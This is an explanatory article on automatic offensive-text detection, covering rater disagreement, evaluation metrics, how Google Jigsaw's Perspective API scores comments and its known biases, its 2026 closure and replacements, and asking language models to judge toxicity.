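# Judging whether a text is offensive: language models and toxicity classifiers

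## What counts as offensive, and how a judgement is scored

Offensive-text detection is the automatic judgement of whether a piece of writing is rude, insulting or demeaning to a person or group. News sites and social media platforms use it to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. AI developers use it to clean training data and to check what their own models write. Two kinds of program do this work. The first is a toxicity classifier, a model trained only for this task, which gives each text a score, usually between 0 and 1. The best-known classifier, Perspective, comes from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and closes at the end of 2026. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. The second is a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which anyone can ask in plain words whether a comment is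 offensive.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, and it writes whole passages by doing this repeatedly. The raw predictor tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers train it further. In instruction tuning, they show the model written instructions paired with the answers they want. Safety training teaches a chat model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful output, often by having people compare candidate answers and then adjusting the model towards the ones they preferred. A model with good safety training declines to explain how to make cocaine but still says where to buy a can of coke (both requests come from *Please note that I'm just an AI*, Dönmez, Vu and Falenska, 2024). None of this training necessarily includes practice at telling offensive text from harmless text.

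### Four overlapping terms

Offensive text, in the broad sense, is text that human raters, the people who label texts, say is rude, insulting or demeaning to a person or group. The definition relies on raters because no list of words can settle whether a text is offensive. The drawback is that every dataset words the question to its raters differently.

Perspective's version of offensiveness is toxicity, which *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". The raters' instructions do not quite match that definition. Hate speech is a narrower category, an attack on a person or group because of a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Hartmann and colleagues complain,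 with reason, that researchers often measure toxicity and report the result as a finding about hate speech. A microaggression is an everyday slight, sometimes unintended, that conveys a demeaning view of a marginalised group, and it may contain no rude words.

Suppose someone replies to a comment on a news article with "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman." The reply is phrased as a compliment, but it is also a microaggression, and most raters would probably agree that it could offend somebody. It is less clear whether it is toxic, since many readers would be annoyed but stay in the discussion. It is hardly hate speech, because a backhanded compliment falls short of an attack. If the reply were instead "Badly argued, you clown," it would be rude to a person and therefore offensive and arguably toxic, but it would be neither hate speech nor a microaggression because it doesn't target a group.

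Ordinary readers also distinguish between these words. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), participants explained what they look for when deciding whether a post is "offensive", "hateful" or "toxic". Each participant saw only one of the words. Insults and demeaning remarks came up in about 60% of the answers about "toxic" and about 43% of those about "offensive". About one in ten answers about "toxic" mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments, but none of the answers about "hateful" did. So if two datasets used different words, their annotators were answering different questions, even if both datasets put the answers under the same heading.

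### From several raters to one label

Researchers usually show each text to several raters, often people who do small paid tasks online, and take the majority answer. They treat this answer, called the human label, as correct. A model's reported accuracy is how often it agrees with these labels.

*Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) introduced a corpus of 44,671 posts that later researchers have used to test language models. About 16,000 come from Reddit, mostly from forums for deliberately offensive jokes, and include some 2,000 examples of microaggressions. Nearly 17,000 come from existing Twitter datasets built to study abuse, and another 12,000 from hate communities such as the white-supremacist forum Stormfront. The posts are therefore far from a random sample of the internet. Three raters from the US or Canada read each post and answered whether it could be "offensive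 to anyone" (yes, maybe or no), a deliberately low bar meant to catch more offensive posts. They also answered questions about the author's intent, any group targeted and any stereotype implied. Raters judged posts offensive 44.8% of the time.

Two raters of the same post agreed about its offensiveness in 76% of cases. About 45% of answers were on the offensive side, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree on about half of the posts (0.45² + 0.55² ≈ 0.505). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here it is roughly 1 − 0.24/0.495, which is close to the published alpha of 0.51 and higher than the 0.22 in one earlier study of toxic language. Raw percentages are misleading without this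 correction. Raters of these posts agreed 94% of the time on whether a post's author belonged to the group it mentioned, but alpha for that question was only 0.17, because nearly every answer was "no".

Civil Comments is a much more ordinary collection of about two million reader comments from independent English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017 (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*). Raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, rebuilt 270,967 reply threads from it, containing 1.25 million comments, and counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters chose one of the two toxic answers. By that rule, 7.6% of the comments are toxic. Most of the comments had exactly four raters, so a comment can count as toxic on a two-two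 tie, without a majority.

Raters' opinions vary widely, and the vote reduces them to a single label. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, point out that a comment gets the same label whether two of three raters or all three call it sexist, and that when the raters split, a model that gives the third rater's answer is marked wrong. They had native speakers label 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and found that models made more errors on the comments the raters disagreed on.

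Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined where raters disagree in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts in which three raters per post each chose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". In the training portion, 48.7% of the posts had at least one dissenter. Among the 950 split posts in the test portion, 42.6% divided the raters only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Carelessness does not explain this well. The raters also highlighted the words behind their labels, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed on such a post, the words both had highlighted made up more than half of the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted identical words and still chose different labels. Three raters per post are too few to rule out honest misreadings, but the raters seem to have seen the same thing and differed over what counts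 as hate speech.

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three classifiers, which matched the label on 80 to 83% of the unanimous posts but only 55 to 58% of the split ones. The researchers interpret this as a failure that better training cannot fix. But part of the drop is expected, because when three raters split two to one, a rater picked at random from the three matches the majority only two-thirds of the time. Even a perfect imitation of one rater would score about 67% on those posts. Some researchers therefore train on the split itself, so that when two of three raters say yes, the target is two-thirds instead of yes. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that this brought their fine-tuned models closer to the raters on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Muhumuza and colleagues found no significant gain on the split posts.

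### How context and the choice of raters change the label

Civil Comments raters saw each comment alone, without the one it replied to. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the post "Keep the hell out". A moderator would probably call it toxic until they saw that it replied to a comment asking for the title of "that 'hell out' movie".

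In an earlier experiment, reported in *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) showed raters 10,000 Wikipedia discussion comments alone and another 10,000 with the parent comment and the discussion title. The share of toxic labels differed between the two sets, but because the sets contained different comments, nobody could tell which comments were rated differently because of context, or in which direction. Xenos and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 10,000 posts that already had Civil Comments labels and collecting new labels from raters who saw the parent comment. The share of raters who found a post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of the posts, fell for 24.3% and rose for 9.6%. For "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", it rose from 37% to 80% when raters saw the taunt it answered.

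Yue and Vance recounted 9,903 of these posts, all replies, by final label. Raters who had not seen the parent comment called 7.2% of them toxic, and raters who had seen it called 1.2% toxic. Xenos and colleagues report a somewhat smaller effect, with 94.7% of posts keeping their yes-or-no label. A net fall of six points would require at least 6% of labels to change, so the two teams must have turned votes into labels slightly differently. A more serious problem is that the second group of raters also differed from the first in other ways. There were five per post instead of ten, and they had been chosen for high accuracy, so some of the gap may come from the raters rather than the parent comment. Even so, anyone who scores a system against the original labels is measuring its agreement with raters who had not seen the parent comment.

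The judgement also depends on who the readers are. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people in the United States and gave each of them 20 comments from a pool of 107,620 that had appeared on Twitter, Reddit or 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a rating of "moderately toxic" or above as toxic. They then estimated how much each trait of a participant changed the odds of a toxic rating, holding the other traits constant. Identifying as LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds by 1.64, and having been a target of toxic content multiplied them by 1.48. The largest effect in the table was for religion, with people for whom it was very important having 1.84 times the odds of people for whom it was not. Having witnessed toxic content aimed at others lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.78. Men and women did not differ detectably. If someone outside a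 group calls 20 comments in 100 toxic, an odds ratio of 1.64 means that an otherwise similar member of the group would call about 29 toxic.

These shifts are real, but the study's design makes disagreement look more common than it is. The team deliberately included more of the comments that pilot raters had disagreed on, so the finding that 85% of comments drew some disagreement would not hold for ordinary posts. Participants also reported their own experience of abuse after rating the comments, so the task may have influenced those answers.

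Raters differ in which texts they find offensive, as well as in how strict they are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found anti-Black posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), and so did more conservative raters (−0.37). But conservative raters found posts in African American English more toxic. A different pool of raters would therefore change which texts count as offensive.

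Muhumuza and colleagues recommend having members of the targeted communities rate the posts about them. These raters would bring knowledge that outsiders lack, though reading the abuse could distress them. Their ratings would still not produce a single right answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group have taken over for their own use), argues that dividing raters simply into members and outsiders misses the differences of opinion within each community.

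### Scoring a system against the labels

Despite these doubts, comparing systems requires fixed labels, and scoring a system against them is a matter of counting. In an invented example, raters have labelled 80 of 1,000 news comments offensive. A classifier gives each comment a score and flags as offensive those that score above a threshold chosen by its operator. The counts below show the same classifier at two thresholds.

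| Outcome | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and flagged | 56 | 72 |
| Offensive, not flagged (misses) | 24 | 8 |
| Harmless but flagged (false alarms) | 44 | 148 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 876 | 772 |

Start with the higher threshold. The flag rate is the share of all comments that the system flags, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are offensive: 56 of 100, or 56%. Recall is the share of offensive comments that the system catches: 56 of 80, or 70%. F1 combines the last two as

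$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which gives 0.62. It always lies closer to the lower of the two figures, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. Many papers also calculate F1 for the harmless class (0.96 here) and report the average of the two, the macro-F1, which comes to 0.79 and looks a good deal more flattering.

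Plain accuracy is 93.2%. That is a poor guide, because a program that flagged nothing at all would score 92%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same spirit as Krippendorff's alpha. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement to expect by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The system flags 10% of comments and the raters label 8% offensive, so chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.836. Kappa is then (0.932 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836), or 0.59, compared with 0 for the program that flags nothing.

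Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises recall to 90% and cuts precision to 33%. F1 falls to 0.48, kappa falls to 0.41, and the flag rate rises to 22%, although the classifier itself has not changed. This matters when comparing a classifier with a language model that answers yes or no. The language model has no visible threshold, but it does have a flag rate. If the two systems flag very different shares of the texts, much of the difference in their scores may reflect how readily they flag texts rather than how well they recognise offensive ones. Yue and Vance address this by also making systems flag as many comments as the raters do. Borkan and colleagues prefer the AUC, which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

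The mix of offensive and harmless texts matters just as much. At the higher threshold, the imaginary classifier catches 70% of offensive comments and wrongly flags 4.8% of harmless ones. The Social Bias Frames test posts that Dönmez and colleagues used include 2,407 offensive posts and 1,940 harmless ones. If the classifier kept the same rates on those posts, its precision would rise from 56% to 95% and its F1 from 0.62 to 0.81, because a smaller share of the texts is harmless. A program that called every post offensive would reach an F1 of 0.71 on that set, and 0.15 on the news comments. A score from a dataset that is half offensive therefore doesn't predict how well a system will do on a comment page.

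Human raters also provide a useful baseline here. Yue and Vance picked one rater at random from each Civil Comments rater group and scored that person against the majority of the others, as they would a machine. These single raters flagged 10.0% of comments, caught 59.5% of those that the others called toxic and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the rest. Those rates imply a precision of about 39% and an F1 of about 0.47. Kappa was 0.43, so a system that reaches 0.43 on these labels agrees with the majority about as well as a single rater does.

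## How a toxicity classifier turns a text into a score

A website that uses Perspective sends it a comment and gets back a set of scores, usually within a fraction of a second. Jigsaw launched the service in 2017. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces it to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women whom the Gamergate harassment campaign had targeted. Jigsaw concluded that abuse drives people out of discussions and that moderators cannot read every comment. The New York Times, an early partner, had comments on only about 10% of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. By 2021 the service was handling 500 million requests a day, VentureBeat reported.

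### From comment to score

Suppose a news site sends Perspective the reply "Badly argued, you clown." The request contains this text and the names of the scores the site wants, but not the article, the comment it answers or anything about the two people. The reply therefore gets the same score whether the writer is insulting a stranger or teasing a friend. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a comment, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention.

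What happens next depends on the language. Jigsaw's early models handled one language each and started from whole words, representing each word as a list of numbers that reflects how people use it. In December 2021, Jigsaw launched a single multilingual model for ten new languages, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe in detail. English and the other existing languages kept their old models at first, with a plan to move them over later. The multilingual model can read English too, and it would process the example like this:

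1. It reads the text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters. An English letter takes up one byte. The model replaces each byte with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training.
2. Around each position it forms blocks of one to four bytes and gives each block a weight. The new vector for position $i$ is the weighted sum $\hat{X}_i = \sum_b P_{b,i} X_{b,i}$, where $X_{b,i}$ is the vector of the block of size $b$ and the weights $P_{b,i}$ add up to 1. The model thus learns for itself which groups of letters belong together, instead of looking words up in a fixed list. It then shortens the sequence by averaging neighbouring positions.
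3. The shortened sequence passes through 28 layers of a transformer, the type of network that language models also use. In each layer, every position takes in information from the others, so the numbers for "clown" can come to reflect the "you" in front of it.
4. The model takes the vector at the first position, $h$, as a summary of the whole comment. For each attribute $k$ it multiplies $h$ by a set of learned weights $w_k$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

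$$s_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_k \cdot h}}$$

Jigsaw first trained this model to fill in missing stretches of text, using general web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then removed the half of the network that writes text and trained the rest on 38 million labelled records, with English the most common language. Reading bytes helps when people disguise their insults. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in Civil Comments with lookalikes, such as "4" or "@" for "a". All the models they tested got worse, but a smaller version of the multilingual model beat the others at every level of disguise, though it had no clear advantage on the undisguised comments.

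Perspective returns separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. "Badly argued, you clown" should score high for insult and low for threat. The scores need not add up to 1, because a comment can be both an insult and a threat. The severe toxicity score is based on the same raters' answers as the toxicity score, but is meant to identify comments they called "very toxic". Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each attribute in one sentence and never explains how the attributes relate. Researchers mostly use only the toxicity score.

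The site then decides what to do with the score. In the sample response of Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, the toxicity score is 0.9. A plugin from the Coral Project, which makes commenting software, has a default threshold of 0.8, so it would reject that comment. If Perspective takes longer than 300 milliseconds to return a score, the plugin skips the check. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers usually set the threshold between 0.5 and 0.7. Jigsaw itself advised against moderating without any human review, saying that such models always make some mistakes.

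### What the number means

Jigsaw's documentation describes the toxicity score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive a comment as toxic. A higher score therefore does not mean a worse comment. A mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a veiled death threat that half the readers overlook.

It is also risky to read 0.8 as "an 80% chance of being toxic". According to a 2017 release note that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Jigsaw normalises the scores on a dataset in which half the comments are toxic. Suppose the scores are exactly right on that dataset, so that four in five comments scoring 0.8 are toxic and the odds are 4 to 1. A real comment section contains far fewer toxic comments, which lowers the odds:

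$$\text{odds on the site} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\pi$ is the share of the site's comments that are toxic. That share is 7.6% in the Civil Comments threads that Yue and Vance rebuilt, so the odds fall to 4 × 0.082, or about 0.33, which is a 25% chance. A comment would need a score above 0.92 to be more likely toxic than not. This assumes that the site's toxic and harmless comments each resemble their counterparts in the balanced dataset, which is only roughly true.

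The same problem affects whole evaluations. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. Its precision still depends heavily on how common toxic comments are where it is used. One very low rate in the table comes from *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for which annotators labeled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in September 2022. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

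| Per 10,000 texts | Balanced test set | News comments, 7.6% toxic | Tweets, 0.7% hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts to catch | 5,000 | 760 | 70 |
| Caught | 4,000 | 608 | 56 |
| Wrongly flagged | 250 | 462 | 497 |
| Precision | 94% | 57% | 10% |

A developer can truthfully report 94% precision on the balanced set, but a moderator using the same classifier on news comments will find that more than four in ten flags are wrong. On the tweets, nine in ten are wrong. Changing the threshold cannot restore the original precision without missing many of the toxic texts the classifier now catches. A site has to label some of its own comments to measure how a given threshold performs there.

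The same score can also mean different things in different languages. Nogara and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, then machine-translated them into English and scored them again. The median toxicity fell from 0.132 to 0.012. The drop probably didn't come from translation softening the insults, because the scores of Italian tweets hardly changed when they were translated into English. With the same threshold, a moderator would remove about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation. A few exact scores also made up more than 10% of the German results, which looks more like a technical fault than a real difference in rudeness. In AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"*, a harmless comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

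### Known faults and their likely causes

Some of Perspective's errors begin with the labels, from which the model learned a broader category of toxicity than the one described to its users. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and also likely to drive someone away. The instructions to raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered any comment that was rude or "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". "Badly argued, you clown" qualifies under the instructions because it is rude, even if it drives nobody away. At least ten raters judged each comment, without seeing the conversation, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label.

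Hartmann and colleagues also question whether toxicity drives people away at all. They cite a field experiment in which people spent less time on social media after toxic posts were removed from their feeds. This is evidence against the definition, but it isn't conclusive, because people may spend longer reading a fight between strangers and still stop posting when they become the target. Jigsaw was worried about the targets.

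The best-known fault is that words for identities can raise the score of a harmless text. Fortune (2017) reported that the sentence "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity. Jigsaw's slides, hosted by the conference organiser Data Council, show a score of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim". The cause is fairly clearly the training data. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* reports an audit in which most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender carried a toxic label. People who attack gay people use the word "gay", and a model trained on comments where the word appears mainly in attacks will give higher scores to texts that contain it.

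Jigsaw tried to fix this by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to a training set of 127,820 examples, so that the training data also included these words in neutral sentences. Rieder and Skop note that this worked well for the 51 identity terms Jigsaw had picked by hand. The fix doesn't settle who should choose the terms, and a group whose name is not on the list may get no benefit. The problem also persisted in the multilingual model. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", Lees and colleagues compared harmless sentences containing the word with toxic sentences that did not. The AUC was 0.5 or lower, which means that a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it at least about half the time. Making a model small enough to answer quickly may add to the problem. *Lost in Distillation*, a study by Jigsaw researchers of small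 models trained to imitate a large one, found losses that did not show up in overall accuracy, especially on comments about identity.

Perspective also tends to give posts in African American English higher scores than they deserve. Raters who don't speak the dialect may mistake its ordinary phrases for rudeness, and the conservative raters in Sap and colleagues' study found such posts more toxic. But Jigsaw has not disclosed who its raters were, so, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, outsiders can't tell whether the bias comes from the raters, their instructions or the choice of texts.

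Classifiers can also miss hostility expressed without hostile words, such as "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman." A reader has to know the stereotype to notice the insult. Lees and colleagues gave their multilingual model extra training on veiled toxicity, including microaggressions, but it reached an AUC of only 0.607, where guessing would give 0.5. Reliance on surface wording also causes errors when somebody quotes abuse to condemn it. In an early test that VentureBeat described, Perspective classified at most 18.4% of such posts correctly. Perspective can also miss open abuse in words that were rare in its training data. Hartmann and colleagues mention a Hindi insult that scored 0.10, although its English equivalent scored 0.97.

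Finally, the scores changed over time, and users often had no way of knowing. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues tested this in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first half of each sentence as a prompt and measure how toxic its continuation is. The prompts' original scores dated from 2020 or earlier. When Pozzobon and colleagues scored the prompts again in February 2023, the number above 0.5 had fallen by 49%, according to the paper, though the counts in its table (21,744 and 11,676) give 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from harmless to toxic.

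This does not necessarily mean that Perspective had got worse. Jigsaw may have removed thousands of false alarms, and the study did not check the new scores against fresh human labels. But the change made comparisons between language models less reliable. HELM, a widely used benchmark, ranked 37 language models partly by how toxic Perspective found their output. Rescoring the same output moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd. A method for making language models less toxic also appeared to improve by almost ten percentage points within months of its publication. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain the change in scores. Jigsaw ran a mailing list for updates but warned that it could not announce all of them.

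### When one tool filters, labels and grades

An error in Perspective matters more because Perspective became a standard tool for building and testing other systems. Of the 241 papers in Hartmann and colleagues' review, 83 tested Perspective itself, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, 29 used it to filter training data for language models, and 18 were critiques. AI companies also used it on a large scale. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, Perspective's lead engineer, Lucy Vasserman, recalled that they would bring as many as billions of texts and ask for scores within a day or a week.

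A developer might use Perspective both to filter a language model's training data and to score the text the trained model writes. Deleting every training text that scores above a threshold removes a lot of abuse, but also too many harmless posts by gay people and speakers of African American English. Veiled insults stay in because they score low. Scoring the model's output with Perspective misses both errors, so the model gets a good score. If the model has learned to write veiled insults, they score low again, and a toxicity score doesn't measure whether the model has learned too little about how gay people talk about themselves.

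Some researchers trained their own classifiers on Perspective's scores instead of human labels, or used the scores to steer language models away from toxic output, and then used Perspective to judge the result. This test is circular, so a classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes does better than one that corrects them.

The logic is sound, but nobody has measured how much harm these loops have done, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. Their concern also applies fully only where Perspective was the only method used to judge toxicity. Even a modest sample of human labels on the model's output would reveal veiled insults that the score misses, though finding out what the filter had removed would require a different kind of test.

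### The case for Perspective

Many people used Jigsaw's Perspective API despite its known faults, partly because it was free. It typically returned a score in about a tenth of a second and worked in 18 languages. Jigsaw also raised the request limit for projects that needed more, so a graduate student could score millions of comments without a budget.

Perspective was also much better documented than its commercial rivals. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists code, many papers and public datasets, including Civil Comments and about 160,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Jigsaw published its own evidence of bias against identity terms, then ran a public competition to reduce it. One of the listed studies also partly defends scoring comments without context, because it found that showing classifiers the previous comment did not make them more accurate. Hartmann and colleagues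 concede that critics know so much about Perspective's failures because of this openness, and that a long list of known failures does not make it worse than tools nobody can inspect.

Perspective worked comparatively well. *ConvAI at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (Pavlopoulos, Thain and colleagues, 2019) reports that it came 12th in a 2019 competition to detect offensive posts, with little or no extra training. The comparison by Tonneau and colleagues is more telling because it used ordinary tweets instead of a collection rich in abuse. They ranked the tweets by each model's score and calculated average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds. A random ranking would get about 0.7%, roughly the share of tweets that were hateful. Ranking by Perspective's identity attack score gave an average precision of 37.7% in French, compared with 16.0% for the best openly available hate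 speech model, and 34.1% against 11.6% in Spanish. Perspective's lead was small in English, 10.1% against 9.0%, and it was just behind in German.

Perspective did not do best everywhere. On tweets from Nigeria, it reached only 8.6%, while an open model reached 30.9%. Even its better results would give a moderator many false alarms, partly because offensive tweets greatly outnumber hateful ones and the models often gave both high scores. On average, about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. A site that also wants to remove ordinary insults would not count those as errors, so these figures understate how well Perspective did its intended job.

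### The closure and two possible replacements

Perspective's service ends on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and reduced demand for such a separate tool. This is plausible, because general language models can now judge comments too, but the announcement gives no usage figures. Jigsaw stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool.

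Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a new classifier's scores match Perspective's, but not to score a new text or to find out how an earlier version of Perspective would have scored an old text.

The obvious substitute for Perspective is Detoxify, a set of open models from the company Unitary. Anyone can download them and keep the same version, so they won't be retrained without the user knowing. But Unitary trained them on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions, so their scores reflect much of Perspective's idea of toxicity. According to their documentation, they tend to rate swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. They cover seven languages, but not German, Arabic or Japanese, which Jigsaw's multilingual competition did not include, so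 sites in those languages would need another classifier.

A site that switches from Perspective to Detoxify also can't assume that its old threshold will work, because there is no good reason to assume that the two tools' scores are probabilities in the same sense. It is safer to label a few hundred of the site's own comments, including enough toxic ones to count how many Detoxify misses, and use the results to choose a new threshold. With that new threshold, Detoxify is probably the closest replacement for an English-language site.

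OpenAI's moderation endpoint is easier to adopt, since it is also free and OpenAI runs it. Hartmann and colleagues argue that it would recreate the dependence users had on Perspective. It sorts texts into thirteen fixed categories, which a site cannot redefine to match its own idea of toxicity. Guard models are more flexible in this respect because they check a text against a written policy. OpenAI can also replace the model behind the endpoint's "latest" label at any time. These limitations may not matter much to a website that mainly wants to catch obvious abuse, but they matter a great deal for research, because a study based on the endpoint could become as hard to repeat as one based on Perspective. Anyone who used the endpoint to evaluate OpenAI's own models would also be judging them by OpenAI's definition of harm.

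## Putting the judgement to a language model as a question

A site that replaces Perspective with a general language model can write its own definition of offensive text instead of accepting Jigsaw's. It sends the model a prompt, usually a plain-language instruction and the comment, and the model writes a reply. Researchers call this zero-shot use when the model has no special training for the task and the prompt contains no worked examples. The site doesn't have to collect thousands of labelled comments, but it has to decide how to ask the question and how to turn the reply into a label, and both decisions change which comments it flags.

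### Five question formats

The table shows five ways of asking a model about the comment "Surprisingly well argued, for a woman."

| Format | Prompt, followed by the comment | From reply to label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "Is this comment offensive? Answer yes or no." | Flag if yes |
| Multiple choice | "Is this comment (A) very toxic, (B) toxic, (C) hard to say or (D) not toxic? Answer with one letter." | Flag if A or B |
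| Graded scale | "This comment is insulting. Answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree)." | Flag from a chosen step upwards |
| 0–100 rating | "How toxic is this comment, from 0 to 100? Give only the number." | Flag above a threshold |
| Checklist | "Is this comment about a group of people?" and, separately, "Does it demean them?" | Flag if a rule is met, such as two yeses |

The simplest approach is to ask the model a yes/no question, but the answer gives the site no threshold to adjust. If the model flags too many texts, the site has to reword the question, which may not help.

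Multiple choice offers a little more control. Yue and Vance gave current models the same four answers and definitions that the Civil Comments raters had used. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose one of the two toxic answers for 22% of comments, about three times the raters' 7.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, they added the probabilities of the two toxic answers and flagged a comment if the total passed one half, which flagged 57% of comments. They also used the same probabilities to rank the comments and flagged only the top 7.6%.

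A graded scale works only if the model uses its steps in order. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, checked this with nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They used Measuring Hate Speech, a corpus of 50,070 social media comments with ten questions about each. The questions run from disrespect and insult up to violence and genocide, and nine of them have five possible answers. The analysis models the choice between each answer $k$ and the one below it:

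$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta$ is how hateful the comment is, $\delta$ is how extreme the question is, $\alpha$ is how reluctant the rater is to give hateful answers, and $\tau_k$ is the height of the step up to answer $k$. Each step should be higher than the last, because "strongly agree" should require a more hateful comment than "agree" does. On dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the models' steps were out of order, so a middle answer did not reliably indicate a moderately hateful comment. The models still agreed well with one another (an agreement alpha of 0.758 on violence), so a study that reported only agreement would have missed the problem. The corpus's creators had already merged the five answers on genocide into two because human raters' steps were also out of order.

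Question order also affected some models' answers. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, so that the one about genocide came first, the four least capable models became less likely to give hateful answers. Their odds of moving up a step fell by 24% to 46%. The other five models showed no significant change.

Asking for a 0–100 rating lets the site use a threshold again. But the model writes the number as text, and a rating of 70 need not mean a 70% chance that raters would call the comment toxic. As with Perspective, the site has to set the threshold using its own labelled comments.

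### The self-diagnosis score

A yes/no question can also produce a score if the user can see the model's probabilities. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, used this to test whether models trained only to predict words could recognise toxic text. They called the method self-diagnosis because they wanted models to check their own output, but it works on any text. The prompt puts the text in quotation marks, asks a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and ends with "Answer:". The model then calculates a probability for every word that could come next.

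Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.12 and "No" a probability of 0.28. The other 0.60 is spread over words that don't answer the question. Neither 0.12 nor 0.28 is much use alone, since both depend on how much probability went elsewhere. The useful quantity is the probability of "Yes" given that the next word is one of the two. The next word can't be both, so the probability of getting either is their sum, and the rule for conditional probability gives

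$$s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})} = \frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.28} = 0.30$$

The text counts as harmless at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.25. Schick and colleagues chose their thresholds using 2,000 example texts, so even this method needed some labels.

The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If "Yes" had probability 0.0012 and "No" had probability 0.0028, the score would still be 0.30, even though the model would almost never reply with either word.

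Larger models did much better than smaller ones when Schick and colleagues tested them on six attributes that Perspective scores, such as toxicity and threat. The smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), did no better than chance on any of them. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and a T5 model with 11 billion averaged 87.3%.

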